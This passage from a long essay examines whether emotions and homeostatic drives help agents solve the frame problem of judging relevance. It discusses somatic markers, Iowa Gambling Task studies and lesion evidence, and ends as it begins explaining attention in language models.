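Consider an imaginary garden robot that should have its battery at 80% and its motor at 40 °C. The battery is at 40% and the motor is at 70 °C, so they are 40 and 30 points away from their set points. If we measure the drive as an ordinary straight-line distance, D = √(40² + 30²) = 50. With β = 1, the robot has these options:

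- Charging the battery to 80% leaves only the heat, so D falls to 30 and the reward is 20.
- Cooling the motor to 40 °C in the shade leaves only the low battery, so D falls to 40 and the reward is 10.

The charger is the better choice. On another day the battery is at 50% and the motor is at 80 °C. The drive is again 50, but now charging earns 10 and the shade earns 20. If both variables are already at their set points, charging the battery to 90% earns −10. Charging can therefore help or harm the robot, depending on its state, whereas Hilpert and colleagues' cleaning robot always earned the same reward for a patch of dirt. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this dependence on internal state can also explain some animal behaviour that looks irrational if rewards are assumed to have fixed values.

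An internal need can therefore change what an agent should attend to, much as opponent processing requires. But in this example the designer chose the two variables and their set points, and treated one percentage point of charge as equal to one degree of heat. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats homeostatic regulation as a formal problem, shows how to solve it by calculating with the whole range of possible outcomes, and proves that Keramati and Gutkin's reward is exactly what converts the task into ordinary reinforcement learning. A critic of Jaeger's could take this as proof that computers can handle stakes, but Jaeger could reply that it shows the robot is still solving a problem that someone else defined.

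Animals didn't choose their set points either. Natural selection set a person's normal body temperature, for example. But the garden robot lacks the self-production that Jaeger and colleagues describe. It doesn't make its own battery, and a flat battery only stops it until someone recharges it. Heylighen has a similar doubt about robots in general, because their hard, inert bodies need little except electricity, while an organism has to regulate an immense network of chemical processes to stay alive. Man and Damasio's soft robot would be more sensitive to damage, but it would not build itself.

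*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* reports a more direct test of what stakes contribute. Simulated agents learned to look after their own internal states alongside a partner. They learned to help the partner when its distress also worsened their own state, but not when they could only observe its state. Information about the partner's need was not enough to make that need relevant to what they did.

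This supports the idea that information needs some kind of evaluation before it can guide action, but it doesn't show that the evaluation has to concern the agent's own survival. These agents earned reward only by looking after themselves, so they had no reason to help until the researchers connected the partner's state to their own. If the researchers had instead rewarded an agent directly for its partner's well-being, an agent with nothing at stake might also have learned to help.

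An agent's own stakes can also direct its attention to the wrong things. A hedgehog asleep under a pile of leaves doesn't affect the garden robot's battery or motor temperature, so a drive to protect them wouldn't make the robot check the leaves before shredding them. A robot that cared only about its own condition would have to learn from some other source that the hedgehog matters.

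## The case that affect presupposes relevance

The garden robot overlooks the hedgehog in the leaves because it cares only about its battery and its motor. Sceptics think a wider range of feelings would not solve this problem, because a feeling can direct attention to the right thing only if the agent already understands the situation to some extent. If they are right, feelings cannot explain how an agent first finds what is relevant.

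### One knife, two feelings

Of the four hypotheses, Ransom accepts only that emotions help with the intracontext problem, and denies that they solve it alone or help with the intercontext problem at all. Each hypothesis also has weaker and stronger versions. In a weaker version, for instance, emotions might limit which actions a person considers but not which consequences, or guide decisions about what to do but not about what to believe.

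The main argument is that somatic markers, the learned bodily reactions in Damasio's theory, can't solve the intercontext problem, which is how to recognize what kind of situation one is in. On the proposed solution, people recognize the situation by attending to whatever carries a marker. But a knife is a useful tool to someone making supper and a threat in an attacker's hand, so most people will have at least two markers for knives. Which one comes back depends on whether the person is at a supper or in an attack. The person therefore has to recognize the situation before the right marker can return, so the marker can't be what enabled them to recognize it.

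Ransom thinks most things are like the knife. The prospect of an exam feels different to a student who has studied than to one who hasn't. Some feelings arise only from a combination of things. Charles Darwin observed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, although people don't usually find either soup or beards disgusting.

Ransom also rejects the suggestion that emotions might help a little alongside something else that identifies the context, because that other thing would then determine what is relevant by itself.

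Sabramiz (2026) makes a similar objection to de Sousa in *Humans' Emotional Capacity as a Solution to the Frame Problem*. A hiker meets a bear, and fear narrows the hiker's attention to what matters for survival. But the same bear behind glass at the zoo would have delighted the hiker. Presumably the hiker felt fear because the lack of a barrier had already registered. If so, what stands out determines the hiker's emotion, which reverses de Sousa's explanation.

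### The regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, gave a reason to think that recognizing the context is the hard part. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, a program can recognize two dots in a picture as eyes only if it has already recognized a face. To recognize the face, it must pick out features such as the hair from the shadows and highlights, and those features are relevant only in a setting where faces are likely, such as a home. To recognize the home, it must treat the people in the picture as significant and the clouds as insignificant, which requires a still broader context, so the programmer confronts "a regress of contexts".

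Ransom adds that even a finite regress causes trouble if the agent can't get through it in time. Telling the agent to use only the relevant parts of each earlier context doesn't shorten the regress, because the agent would have to work out which parts those are.

Silenzi (2018), in *El Problema de Marco y la aptitud de las emociones para resolver*, argues that appealing to emotions only moves the regress to other unsolved problems. Emotions seemed to offer a way out because a person doesn't consult a rule before being frightened. Elgin's diner, for example, attends to the smoke without asking what justifies attending to it. But we still need to know why the diner's feeling was directed at the smoke, and why such feelings are usually right.

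Silenzi draws on Daniel Dohrn, who asks why selecting by emotion should work better than selecting at random, since tossing a coin would also end deliberation. If the only argument for emotions is that reason leaves a gap, we cannot tell how well they fill it. Silenzi also draws on Wild, who asks how someone could justify trusting a feeling of relevance. The person can give a further reason, which needs its own justification, refuse to give one, or argue in a circle by appealing to the success that is in question.

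Wild's objection is less damaging than it looks. An agent can benefit from its feelings without justifying them, just as people can see without a theory of why their eyes are reliable. Silenzi acknowledges that the critics' argument reflects a preference for theories of knowledge that value reflection over immediate response. A feeling could meet Dennett's standard of being reliable without being foolproof even if the agent couldn't justify it.

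Dohrn's question also has a partial answer, which is that a somatic marker, unlike a coin toss, carries information about the past. If strangers who resemble the restaurant owner's first partner often turn out to be cheats, her unease will predict cheating better than chance. This works only if the new case resembles the old ones in the right way. When she meets a charming stranger who wants to marry her sister, something has to classify this as another business swindle, a romance or both. So Silenzi is right that the regress moves, but it moves to the question of how people extend what they have learned to new cases, which researchers can at least study.

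In the 2026 paper, Silenzi grants that emotions make the selection quick but finds no guarantee that they discard only what is irrelevant, which they would have to do to stop the regress.

### Why emotions cannot do even the easier half alone

Even when an agent knows the context, it still has to choose which options and consequences to consider. Evans thought emotions could guide where it searches first, but Ransom points out that he never explained how. One rule would be to consider the most emotionally charged option first. That works if the option already has an emotional marker, as a restaurant does when its oysters once made you ill. An unfamiliar option has no marker, so the agent would have to imagine its consequences to find out how it felt about them, which is the search the rule was supposed to limit.

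Ransom gives four reasons why emotions can't solve the intracontext problem alone:

1. Other things also limit which options come to mind, including resources, habits and background knowledge. Most people never consider taking a private helicopter to work, however much they would enjoy it.
2. Many decisions leave people cold. They care about the outcome but have no markers for the consequences that matter. Damasio's patients, who supposedly can't revive their markers, still solve moral and practical problems in the laboratory.
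3. Emotions seem to be of little use in working out what to believe, since the same patients show no deficits in theoretical reasoning.
4. People don't always avoid what feels bad or pursue what feels good. They watch horror films, speak in public and give up cigarettes.

The first reason is enough to refute the claim that emotions alone determine what is relevant. The third is less secure, because Hookway's feelings of comfort and discomfort with a generalization might not depend on the brain region that these patients have lost. Ransom also allows that the patients may have a limited deficit that nobody has noticed, perhaps in reasoning by analogy. The fourth reason is about choice rather than relevance. A nervous speaker who speaks anyway has overruled the fear, but the fear may still have made the speaker think about difficult questions the audience might ask.

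Ransom concludes that emotions are one of several kinds of heuristic, or rule of thumb, that reduce the number of options and consequences to consider. Wild, whom Silenzi cites, lists others, such as asking an expert, settling for what is good enough or following a maxim like "never change a winning team". On this view, emotions help an agent judge relevance within a context but are not sufficient, and none of these arguments shows that they are required.

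Ransom goes further and says that emotions are unlikely to help a generally intelligent machine much. That doesn't follow, because one heuristic among many can still be worth having, and how much a machine would gain from it depends on what its other heuristics already do.

### Emotions as by-products

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who has worked on AI since the 1970s, has a different objection. He and Monica Croucher argued in 1981 that emotions are a by-product of the mechanisms an intelligent agent needs if it has many motives and limited resources. Such an agent needs a filter that keeps most new motives from interrupting its current thinking but lets urgent ones through. The filter has to be quick and crude, because thinking carefully about each possible interruption would itself interrupt the agent.

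A crude filter makes mistakes. Imagine a woman trying to finish her tax return while her brother is in surgery. She can do nothing for him until the evening, but thoughts of him keep interrupting her. On Sloman's view, her emotional state is partly this loss of control over her attention. The filter is useful, but the disturbance has no function of its own. He compares it to a computer that runs so many programs at once that it spends most of its time switching between them, although nobody built a mechanism for that.

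Simon called the interrupt itself "emotion", so he and Sloman disagree partly about words. They could agree on an agent's design and still disagree about whether it needs emotions. In the terms used here, Sloman's agent does need a valence signal. While the agent is working, its filter has to compare how important and urgent the surgery and the tax return are, even if the comparison is rough and involves no feeling. The filter also has to solve a small relevance problem, because it must recognize that a message from the hospital is urgent before the agent has thought about it.

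Sloman also denies that Damasio's patients show that intelligence requires emotion, since their injuries may have damaged a control mechanism on which both emotional responses and sensible decisions depend. He is right that losing two abilities together doesn't show that one depends on the other. But Damasio's explanation could still be true, and it would be more plausible if the loss of bodily signals were found to predict bad decisions in some detail.

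### Alarms that need no context

The argument from the knife assumes that feelings change with the context, but some hardly do. Ransom considers a rabbit that sees a hawk swooping towards it. The rabbit runs, whatever it was doing before, and it seems to become afraid without first working out what situation it is in.

Ransom replies that few things are as consistently bad for people as hawks are for rabbits, and that running away is a reflex, whereas the frame problem is about responding flexibly to new circumstances. The second point is true of the rabbit's alarm but not of every alarm. In Ransom's own example, an earthquake could make the missing milk irrelevant to the woman at the supermarket. A shaking floor is alarming almost everywhere, and her alarm is enough for her to know that she should stop shopping. She can then think flexibly about shelves, glass and exits. Here an emotion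 does help with the intercontext problem, because it lets her recognize that the context has changed without having identified the new one. Ransom is therefore wrong to reject that hypothesis completely.

She might instead realize that she is late for dinner with a friend. Nothing in the supermarket has a fixed connection with being late. A clock showing ten past seven will alarm her only if she connects it with the dinner, and by then she has already seen that the time is relevant. Most everyday changes of context are probably more like the dinner than the earthquake, so fixed alarms cover only a small part of the problem.

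Fixed responses do show that Dreyfus's regress is avoidable. On Wheeler's reading, the regress arises because the program starts with data that mean nothing outside a context. It then needs rules to interpret the data, and further rules to determine when the first ones apply. The cricket does not need these rules. Its hearing works only for the right song, so the mechanism "brings a context of activity along with it" when it switches on. Wheeler thinks people could acquire such mechanisms by learning. The regress is therefore an objection to one way of building an agent. An emotion that works like the cricket's hearing would avoid it, but so would a mechanism without emotion, such as the cricket's hearing.

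### Whether one has to come first

Ransom's argument also assumes that the agent identifies the context before it has the feeling. But the two might develop together, each influencing the other. In *Interactively converging on context-sensitive representations*, French and Anselme (1999) propose something similar for thought in general. They suggest that an agent's representation of its situation emerges from continual interaction between its perceptions, its current thoughts and its long-term memory, without any of these having to be settled before the others come into play.

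A toy calculation shows how this could work for the knife. Someone comes home late and sees a figure in the kitchen holding one. Let *e* be how threatening the scene looks on the evidence so far, *f* the person's fear, and *t* the person's estimate of the threat, all on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step

t = e + 0.5 × f

and the fear then rises or falls to match *t*. If *e* is 0.2 and the person starts with no fear, the estimate goes from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.35 and settles at 0.4. Meanwhile, the mounting fear draws the person's eyes from the blade to the face. It is a flatmate slicing a lemon. The evidence falls to 0.05, and both the estimate and the fear sink towards 0.1.

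In this example, the person didn't have to identify the situation before feeling afraid. A vague impression caused some fear, the fear prompted a closer look, and the closer look corrected both the impression and the fear. So even though the right feeling depends on the context, that doesn't prove that recognizing the context comes first. Nor does it prove that feeling plays no part in judging what is relevant, because without the fear the person might not have looked at the face so soon.

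The process can also go wrong. If we replace 0.5 with 1, so that fear counts for more, the estimate climbs from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with no new evidence, and seeing the flatmate doesn't bring it down. Mutual adjustment doesn't guarantee that the agent will settle quickly, or that the evidence will support its answer. The example also takes the difficult part for granted, because it already contains a variable for threat and assumes that the blade and the face count as evidence of a threat and the wallpaper doesn't.

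Some robots work in roughly this way. Wheeler describes small artificial neural networks in which simulated chemicals spread and change how the cells respond, while the cells' activity releases more of the chemicals. Researchers used simulated evolution to design such networks to steer robots in homing and discrimination tasks, which are much simpler than everyday judgments of relevance, such as noticing that one is late for dinner. Wheeler suggests that this two-way influence, on a much larger scale, could be how brains adapt to an open-ended range of contexts, but admits that the evidence is "far from decisive".

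### Barth's principle

In *Is There a Place for Emotions in Solutions to the Frame Problem?*, Barth (2024) generalizes the argument from the knife into the principle that "no context-dependent feature can play a non-trivial role" in a solution. Emotions depend on context, so they can't play such a role, however important they are to thinking in other ways. Barth's doctoral thesis, *Representational Cognitive Pluralism* (2024), extends similar reasoning to moods, heuristics and Wheeler's two-way influences. Barth grants that a melancholy mood can change how someone interprets a situation, but denies that this explains how people are sensitive to relevance in the first place. He argues that heuristics fail because something has to choose the right one, and that two-way influences fail because we could describe dozens of them without learning why, together, they pick out what matters.

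Learning by itself fails too. Barth appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorems state that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems, so a method that does well on some problems has to do badly on others. Barth infers that a learner needs the right biases for each domain, and asks how it could know which biases are right before it knows anything about the domain.

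The theorems are correct, but they count every possible problem equally, including those in a world where the past does not help predict the future, and nobody has to act in such a world. In our world, nearby things tend to affect one another and similar causes tend to have similar effects, so one set of biases can work in many domains. The language models that learned to reason by being trained on reward, for example, acquired a broad ability to find relevant methods in mathematics without a separate learning method for each branch.

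That success suggests that the principle rules out too much. People also judge relevance well much of the time, so some mechanism must be able to do it. Since different things are relevant in different contexts, the mechanism has to respond differently in each. If that makes it "context-dependent", the principle excludes every possible solution, including Barth's own. Barth proposes that sensitivity to relevance is a "cognitive gadget", the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's term for a mental mechanism inherited through culture rather than genes. The gadget biases thinking towards what a culture treats as relevant in each context, so its effects also vary with context.

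Barth could be using "context-dependent" more narrowly, to describe a feature that can't work until something else has identified the context. The principle is then true, and almost obvious, because a mechanism that needs the context identified first can't be what identifies it. But the knife example shows only that the right feeling varies with the situation, not that emotions need something else to identify the situation first.

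The argument succeeds against markers that attach to single objects, because an agent with one good marker and one bad marker for knives, and nothing else to go on, would have no way to choose between them. But it doesn't succeed against an agent that evaluates whole scenes. In Darwin's example, people who see soup in a beard are disgusted at once, without first classifying the situation and then looking up the appropriate feeling. Similarly, an agent could learn to respond with alarm to a knife in a stranger's raised hand and with indifference to one beside an onion, and the alarm could then help it recognize that it was under attack.

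Ransom and Barth could fairly reply that most of the selecting would have happened while the agent was learning which combinations to respond to, and that the same learning could have attached the label "attack" instead of a feeling. The label would identify the context just as well. But the label alone wouldn't make the agent stop chopping onions. Something would also have to rank the attack above the supper, and a numerical priority could do that as well as fear could.

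## What brain injury and bodily signals show

An artificial agent might use numerical priorities to rank responding to an attack above eating supper, but the human brain may be able to do this only through emotion. If so, people who lose their emotional responses should become worse at telling what matters. Damasio developed his theory of somatic markers to explain the behavior of patients who seemed to have lost these responses through brain injury.

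### Elliot

The best known of these patients is a man Damasio calls Elliot and medical papers call EVR. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, summarize his history. He was responsible until the age of 35, when surgery to remove a brain tumour left him with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. He became too unreliable and disorganized to keep his job, and he went bankrupt in an ill-advised business. His marriage ended, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning.

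In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient who made poor decisions after brain damage. The only other significant change Damasio noticed was that the patient had largely stopped experiencing feelings. Because the two changes occurred together, he suspected that feeling was part of reasoning. Sutskever had a similar patient in mind when he compared emotions to a value function.

Elliot may not have had trouble judging relevance. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes the original case report on two of his decisions. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He discussed each one's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, drove to each to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide. He also invested all his savings with a former coworker who had a dubious reputation and had been fired from their company, against the advice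 of his family and friends.

Everything Elliot considered about the restaurants was relevant to where to eat, whereas Dennett's R1D1 wasted time proving that the walls would stay the same colour. But Elliot couldn't tell which considerations mattered most, or when he had considered enough. In the case of the coworker, other people told him the relevant fact, but he didn't give it enough weight.

Damasio similarly suggests, in a passage quoted in *How Only Being Able to Use Logic to Make Decisions Destroyed a Man's Life* (2020), that Elliot's cold-blooded reasoning kept him from giving different values to different options, which made his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat". Elliot could still think of plenty of options when given a hypothetical problem about ethics, business or making friends. His case therefore suggests that emotions help people weigh options and stop deliberating,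 but not that they help people think of options.

Other patients with similar damage do have trouble thinking of options. Schneider and Koenigs describe a simulated apartment search in which such patients took longer than healthy people and found fewer feasible solutions. In another experiment, patients came up with fewer workable ways to deal with an angry friend at a party, or with a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. So the damage can make part of the intracontext frame problem harder to solve, but these experiments don't show whether the loss of emotion is responsible.

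### A game with four decks

Damasio's laboratory devised the Iowa Gambling Task to reproduce the patients' failures under controlled conditions. A player receives $2,000 in play money and draws cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this. Every card wins money, and some cards also lose money. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the first ten cards of each deck:

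| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, once | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $50, five times | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, once | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as the other decks but lose money in the long run. Deck B is especially tempting because a player who draws only from it is $800 ahead after eight cards, but the ninth card leaves the player $350 behind.

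The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly from excitement or worry. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) reports that healthy players began to choose well, and to show a skin response ahead of risky choices, before they knew which strategy was best. Patients with prefrontal damage never developed this anticipatory response and went on choosing badly. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues add that the patients did respond after they had won or lost, and lacked only the response in the five seconds before a choice.

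These results made the somatic marker hypothesis famous, but the game is a poor test of relevance. The player knows from the start that there are four options and that only money counts. The player never has to do anything like noticing that a missing carton of milk has stopped mattering. At most, the player has to discover that the losses matter more than the size of the gains.

### What the players know

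Healthy players may not need a bodily hunch if they already know which decks are good. The 1997 experiment tested their knowledge by pausing the game from time to time and asking what they knew and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when they answer such broad questions, especially things they aren't sure of.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore asked 20 students more specific questions after the first 20 cards and after every ten cards from then on. The students rated each deck and estimated its gains, the frequency of its losses and their average size. From these estimates, the researchers calculated what each student ought to expect from a deck. For example, a student who thinks a deck pays $100 a card and loses an average of $250 on five cards out of ten should expect

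100 − (5/10) × 250 = −25

dollars per card, which is the correct figure for deck A. At every stage, most students knew that one of the two decks that had served them best so far was the best. They reported this more reliably than they acted on it, perhaps because some were still exploring or liked taking risks. Almost every student who chose well could also give reasons that would justify the choice.

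Bechara and colleagues replied that, under their hypothesis, emotional signals help people decide with or without awareness of those signals or of the facts, so the signals don't have to work before a person knows anything. They thought their patients were better evidence, because several patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them.

That is a reasonable defence of somatic markers, but it weakens the case that markers help people judge what is relevant. These patients had already found the most relevant fact in the game, that decks A and B lose money. The marker they lacked, if any, would have made them act on that fact. In Linquist and Bartol's terms, it would work at the last stage of a decision, after the agent has judged what matters.

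The patients may also have failed because they struggled to give up an early preference for deck B, which starts well. People with ventromedial damage often find it hard to change a response that used to earn rewards. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the beginning, the patients played about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues answer that giving up a preference itself requires an emotional "stop" signal. They also point out that the patients do leave a bad deck after a loss, but return to it sooner and more often than healthy players, as if only the latest result counted. This could be because they lack a marker, but it could equally be because they keep a poor running average of past results, and a value function could keep a good one without any emotion.

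Healthy players don't avoid the bad decks as well as the theory predicts. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data and found that students who played under the original procedure took an average of 27 cards from deck B, a bad deck, and 28 from deck D, a good one. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) cites a review in which players chose B as often as D in 13 of 17 studies. People seem to like decks that rarely lose, even when the rare losses outweigh the gains. If somatic markers were guiding these players, they were responding to how often a deck lost and giving too little weight to the size of the losses.

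### How much sweat predicts

The original finding about anticipatory sweating has held up only weakly. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, reviewed 20 studies of 1,364 healthy people. They combined 15 of the studies and found a correlation of r = .22 between the strength of people's anticipatory responses and how well they played. The square of that correlation is about .05, so the responses account for about 5% of the differences in how well people play.

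The theory depends even more on whether people sweat more before choosing a bad deck than before choosing a good one. Only eight studies allowed this comparison, and their combined effect was r = .10, or about 1% of the variation. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results over disappointing ones, has probably inflated this figure. Two studies with only 12 participants each found much larger effects, .73 and .77. If we remove them and keep the other studies' relative weights, the average falls to about .08. The largest study, with 445 participants, found .09, so there may be a real difference, but it is very small.

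The meaning of the response is also unclear. Skin conductance measures arousal, which can accompany hope as well as dread, and some studies found stronger responses before the *good* decks. The response could be a warning that guides the choice, or a result of already knowing that the choice is risky. In a study by Fernie and Tunney, included in the review, people learned to choose well after about 40 cards without developing any difference in their anticipatory responses. Simonovic and colleagues conclude that their results support the hypothesis, but that inconsistent methods and publication bias cast doubt on the effects.

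Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, tried a simpler game in which the better option changes without warning. Players chose between two machines that each paid either +10 or −10 points. One machine won half the time throughout. The other won 70% of the time for the first 40 choices, for an average gain of

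0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

points, and then only 30% of the time, for an average loss of 4. A second experiment had 200 choices and two changes. This comes a little closer to the intercontext frame problem, because players have to notice that what used to be true no longer is.

The players found the better machine and adjusted when the odds changed, though they played worse after a change than before it. Their anticipatory skin conductance didn't reliably predict good choices in either experiment, but each experiment had only 36 participants. If the true correlation between people's anticipatory responses and their performance is .22, a study needs about 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. This number is only a rough guide because each participant made many choices, but Wright and Rakow also recommend very large samples. Their results make a strong effect unlikely but don't rule out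 a weak one.

### People whose bodies send less back

Studying people whose bodies react less is a more direct way to test whether the body matters. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control automatic reactions such as sweating and heart rate degenerate, usually from middle age. People with this disease should do badly at the Iowa task if good decisions depend on feeling the heart pound or the palms sweat. Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses*, found that patients played as well as healthy people. The patients also recognized facial expressions normally and had difficulty only with one test of attributing emotions.

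The review *Decision making in Parkinson's disease* describes a similar but less clear case. People with Parkinson's disease did not show the usual rise in skin conductance before choosing a bad deck. They won somewhat less than healthy players, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Damasio can explain both results with the as-if loop, in which the brain represents a bodily reaction that the body doesn't produce. Heims and colleagues suggest something similar, since their patients had decades of normal reactions before they fell ill. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a normal bodily response supports the theory and a missing one is attributed to simulation by the brain, then measurements of sweat can't count against the theory. That leaves the claim that the brain uses some internal signal of good and bad, which most researchers who study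 decision-making would accept.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* raises a deeper objection to relying on the body. On Damasio's account, the brain has already evaluated a reward or threat before the body reacts and the brain senses that reaction. Bodily signals may also lose information that an agent needs to judge relevance. Someone whose heart is pounding at a business meeting can't tell from that alone whether the cause is the contract, a stranger or coffee.

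### Which features count

Lesley Fellows and Avinash Vaidya have run experiments that address relevance more directly. They tested which features of an option influence a person's judgment, as well as whether the person chooses well.

In *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, Vaidya and Fellows (2015) showed 175 artworks to 33 people with frontal lobe damage and 27 healthy people. The participants rated how much they wanted each work, from −3 to 3, and then chose between pairs of works they had rated zero or higher. Later they rated another 50 of the works again. The patients with ventromedial damage gave consistent ratings, and their choices matched their ratings slightly better than healthy participants' choices matched theirs, so these patients clearly still valued some options more than others.

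But their ratings matched healthy people's less closely than the other patients' ratings did. They had no such trouble judging the pictures' brightness, so they probably saw the pictures normally but valued different things in them. Vaidya and Fellows (2020), in *Under construction*, describe two other studies that identify some of the differences. When these patients chose between political candidates from photographs, they gave less weight than healthy people to how competent a candidate looked, but about the usual weight to how attractive the candidate looked. When they judged art, they gave less weight to its emotional character but the usual weight to simpler qualities such as visual balance.

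A voter who neglects competence is missing something that matters, so this looks like a failure of relevance judgment. It doesn't look much like a loss of feeling, because attractiveness is at least as emotional as competence and the patients still used it. Vaidya and Fellows suggest that the neglected qualities may be those that people must infer from several simpler features. To see that a painting is sad, for example, a viewer may have to relate the expression on a face to what is happening in the scene.

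An experiment with invented objects supports this. The patients could choose correctly when an object's value was the sum of the values of its parts, but had trouble when the value depended on how the parts were combined, as it would if spikes were good on a red object and bad on a blue one.

This matters for the dispute about whether affect presupposes relevance, because Ransom's argument from the knife doesn't work against an agent that evaluates whole scenes. The ventromedial region may help people do this. If so, it helps with relevance mainly by combining features, which an agent could do with or without emotion. The effect also isn't universal, since Messimeris and colleagues report that similar patients weighed the features of houses normally.

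### Attention and misplaced credit

Ventromedial damage also changes what people notice. In a visual search experiment, healthy people's attention later tended to go to a feature that had happened to appear with a reward, but the patients' attention did so less. The region therefore seems to help past rewards influence what stands out, which gives some support to the idea that signals of good and bad control salience. But the feature's link to the reward was incidental, so the patients were in a sense less distracted than the healthy people. The same mechanism would help when things that came with a reward before are likely to matter again.

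Another experiment separated learning about relevant features from ignoring irrelevant ones. The objects varied along three dimensions, and the researchers truthfully told participants that only the least conspicuous one predicted reward. It was as if someone had told you that only the faint texture of a card mattered, and that you should ignore its bright colour and its shape. Vaidya and Fellows report two different kinds of failure:

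- People with ventromedial damage learned less about the relevant dimension, but they were no more likely than healthy people to credit their rewards to the irrelevant ones.
- People with damage to the left lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobe, did credit their rewards to the more conspicuous, irrelevant dimensions.

If a rough, bright card wins, a person with lateral damage may conclude that bright cards are good, despite having just been told that colour doesn't matter. This is the clearest failure to ignore irrelevant information in any of these studies, and it follows damage to a region that researchers associate mainly with attention and goals. Brain imaging suggests that the lateral region helps select the features that suit the current purpose, as when someone shopping for their grandmother ignores their own tastes. Emotional signals may therefore help people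 learn how much a relevant feature is worth, while a different system keeps them from attending to irrelevant ones.

Even this experiment shows only that sticking to what one knows is relevant depends on more than the brain region most closely linked to somatic markers. It doesn't show how people discover what is relevant, because the researchers told participants what was relevant.

### Limits of the evidence from lesions

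Lesion studies and other interventions can show that people need a brain region to make decisions, whereas imaging can show only that the region is active while they decide. It is still difficult to work out what they need the region for.

The ventromedial region is involved in much more than emotion. Schneider and Koenigs list studies in which damage made it harder for people to imagine the future, think about what might have been, or adjust when a reward lost its value. In one experiment, patients kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. Any of these problems could impair judgments of relevance. For example, someone who can't picture next month may not see why next month's rent matters now.

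The damage also rarely stays within one region. An early study found that patients with ventromedial damage felt little regret when a gamble they had turned down would have won. A later study found normal regret in people with purely ventromedial damage and reduced regret in those whose damage lay further to the side. The early patients may therefore have felt little regret because their injuries extended beyond the ventromedial region.

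These patients may not have lost their emotions. Many sweat less than healthy people when they look at disturbing pictures, but Schneider and Koenigs cite a study in which patients responded normally when researchers put them in different moods and were, if anything, more prone to negative feelings. Messimeris and colleagues find little evidence that the damage reduces pleasure. Bechara and Damasio have proposed that the patients lose only the emotions that come from anticipating an event, and keep those that the event itself produces. That would fit the card game, but it would also mean that Elliot and patients like him still have some emotions.

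The age at injury also matters. Elliot had 35 years of ordinary feelings before his operation, and most other patients injured as adults also had years of them. If an agent needs evaluative signals to learn what is relevant but not to judge it later, such patients could keep much of their judgment after losing the signals. Their successes therefore can't show that a person could have learned without emotion, just as the household robot's success with frozen settings can't show that it never needed a reward.

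### A cleaner test

A better experiment would measure which facts people look for separately from how they use them. Suppose participants choose a flat for a client who uses a wheelchair. Each flat comes with 40 face-down cards that give details such as the width of the doors and the colour of the kitchen. The experimenter records which cards a participant turns over before choosing. Halfway through, the client mentions a new job with night shifts, so it now matters whether the street is quiet during the day. In another round, the experimenter hands over the relevant cards and asks only for a choice.

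If emotional signals help people find what is relevant, people without them should turn over the wrong cards but choose well when given the right ones. If the signals only help people weigh what they have found, people without them should turn over the right cards and then choose badly, much as Elliot did with his coworker. The moment when the client mentions the night shifts would test whether people notice a change of context, which the Iowa task barely tests.

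The participants would have to include people with ventromedial damage, people with lateral damage and people with reduced bodily feedback. The researchers would have to measure each person's emotional responses during the task instead of inferring them from the injury, and match the groups for memory and the ability to imagine the future. Even then, a difference between the groups could come from something else the injury destroyed. To rule that out, researchers would have to weaken only the emotional signal and see whether the person chose different cards. Nobody can yet do this in a human brain. As Messimeris and colleagues point out, most methods of stimulating the brain from outside reach only its surface, and the ventromedial region lies deeper.

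## How well language models pick out what matters

Experiments on language models are easier to control, because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times and change one word of it. Language models are also an important test case because nobody built emotions into them, yet they can discuss almost any subject, which takes a good sense of what is relevant. In 2026, a question about a car wash showed that they could miss something most people see at once.

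### How a model selects context

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. It receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then calculates the prediction error, or loss:

loss = −log P(actual next token)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was only 0.01. The software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this across a very large collection of text.

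To predict well, a language model has to use the right parts of the earlier text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model needs to connect "it" with "class". The model makes this connection through attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, the dominant design for language models.

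The model represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. From this vector it computes three others: a query (roughly, what information the token needs), a key (what kind of information it offers) and a value (the information itself). Training determines how the model computes all three. The weight that token i gives to token j is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

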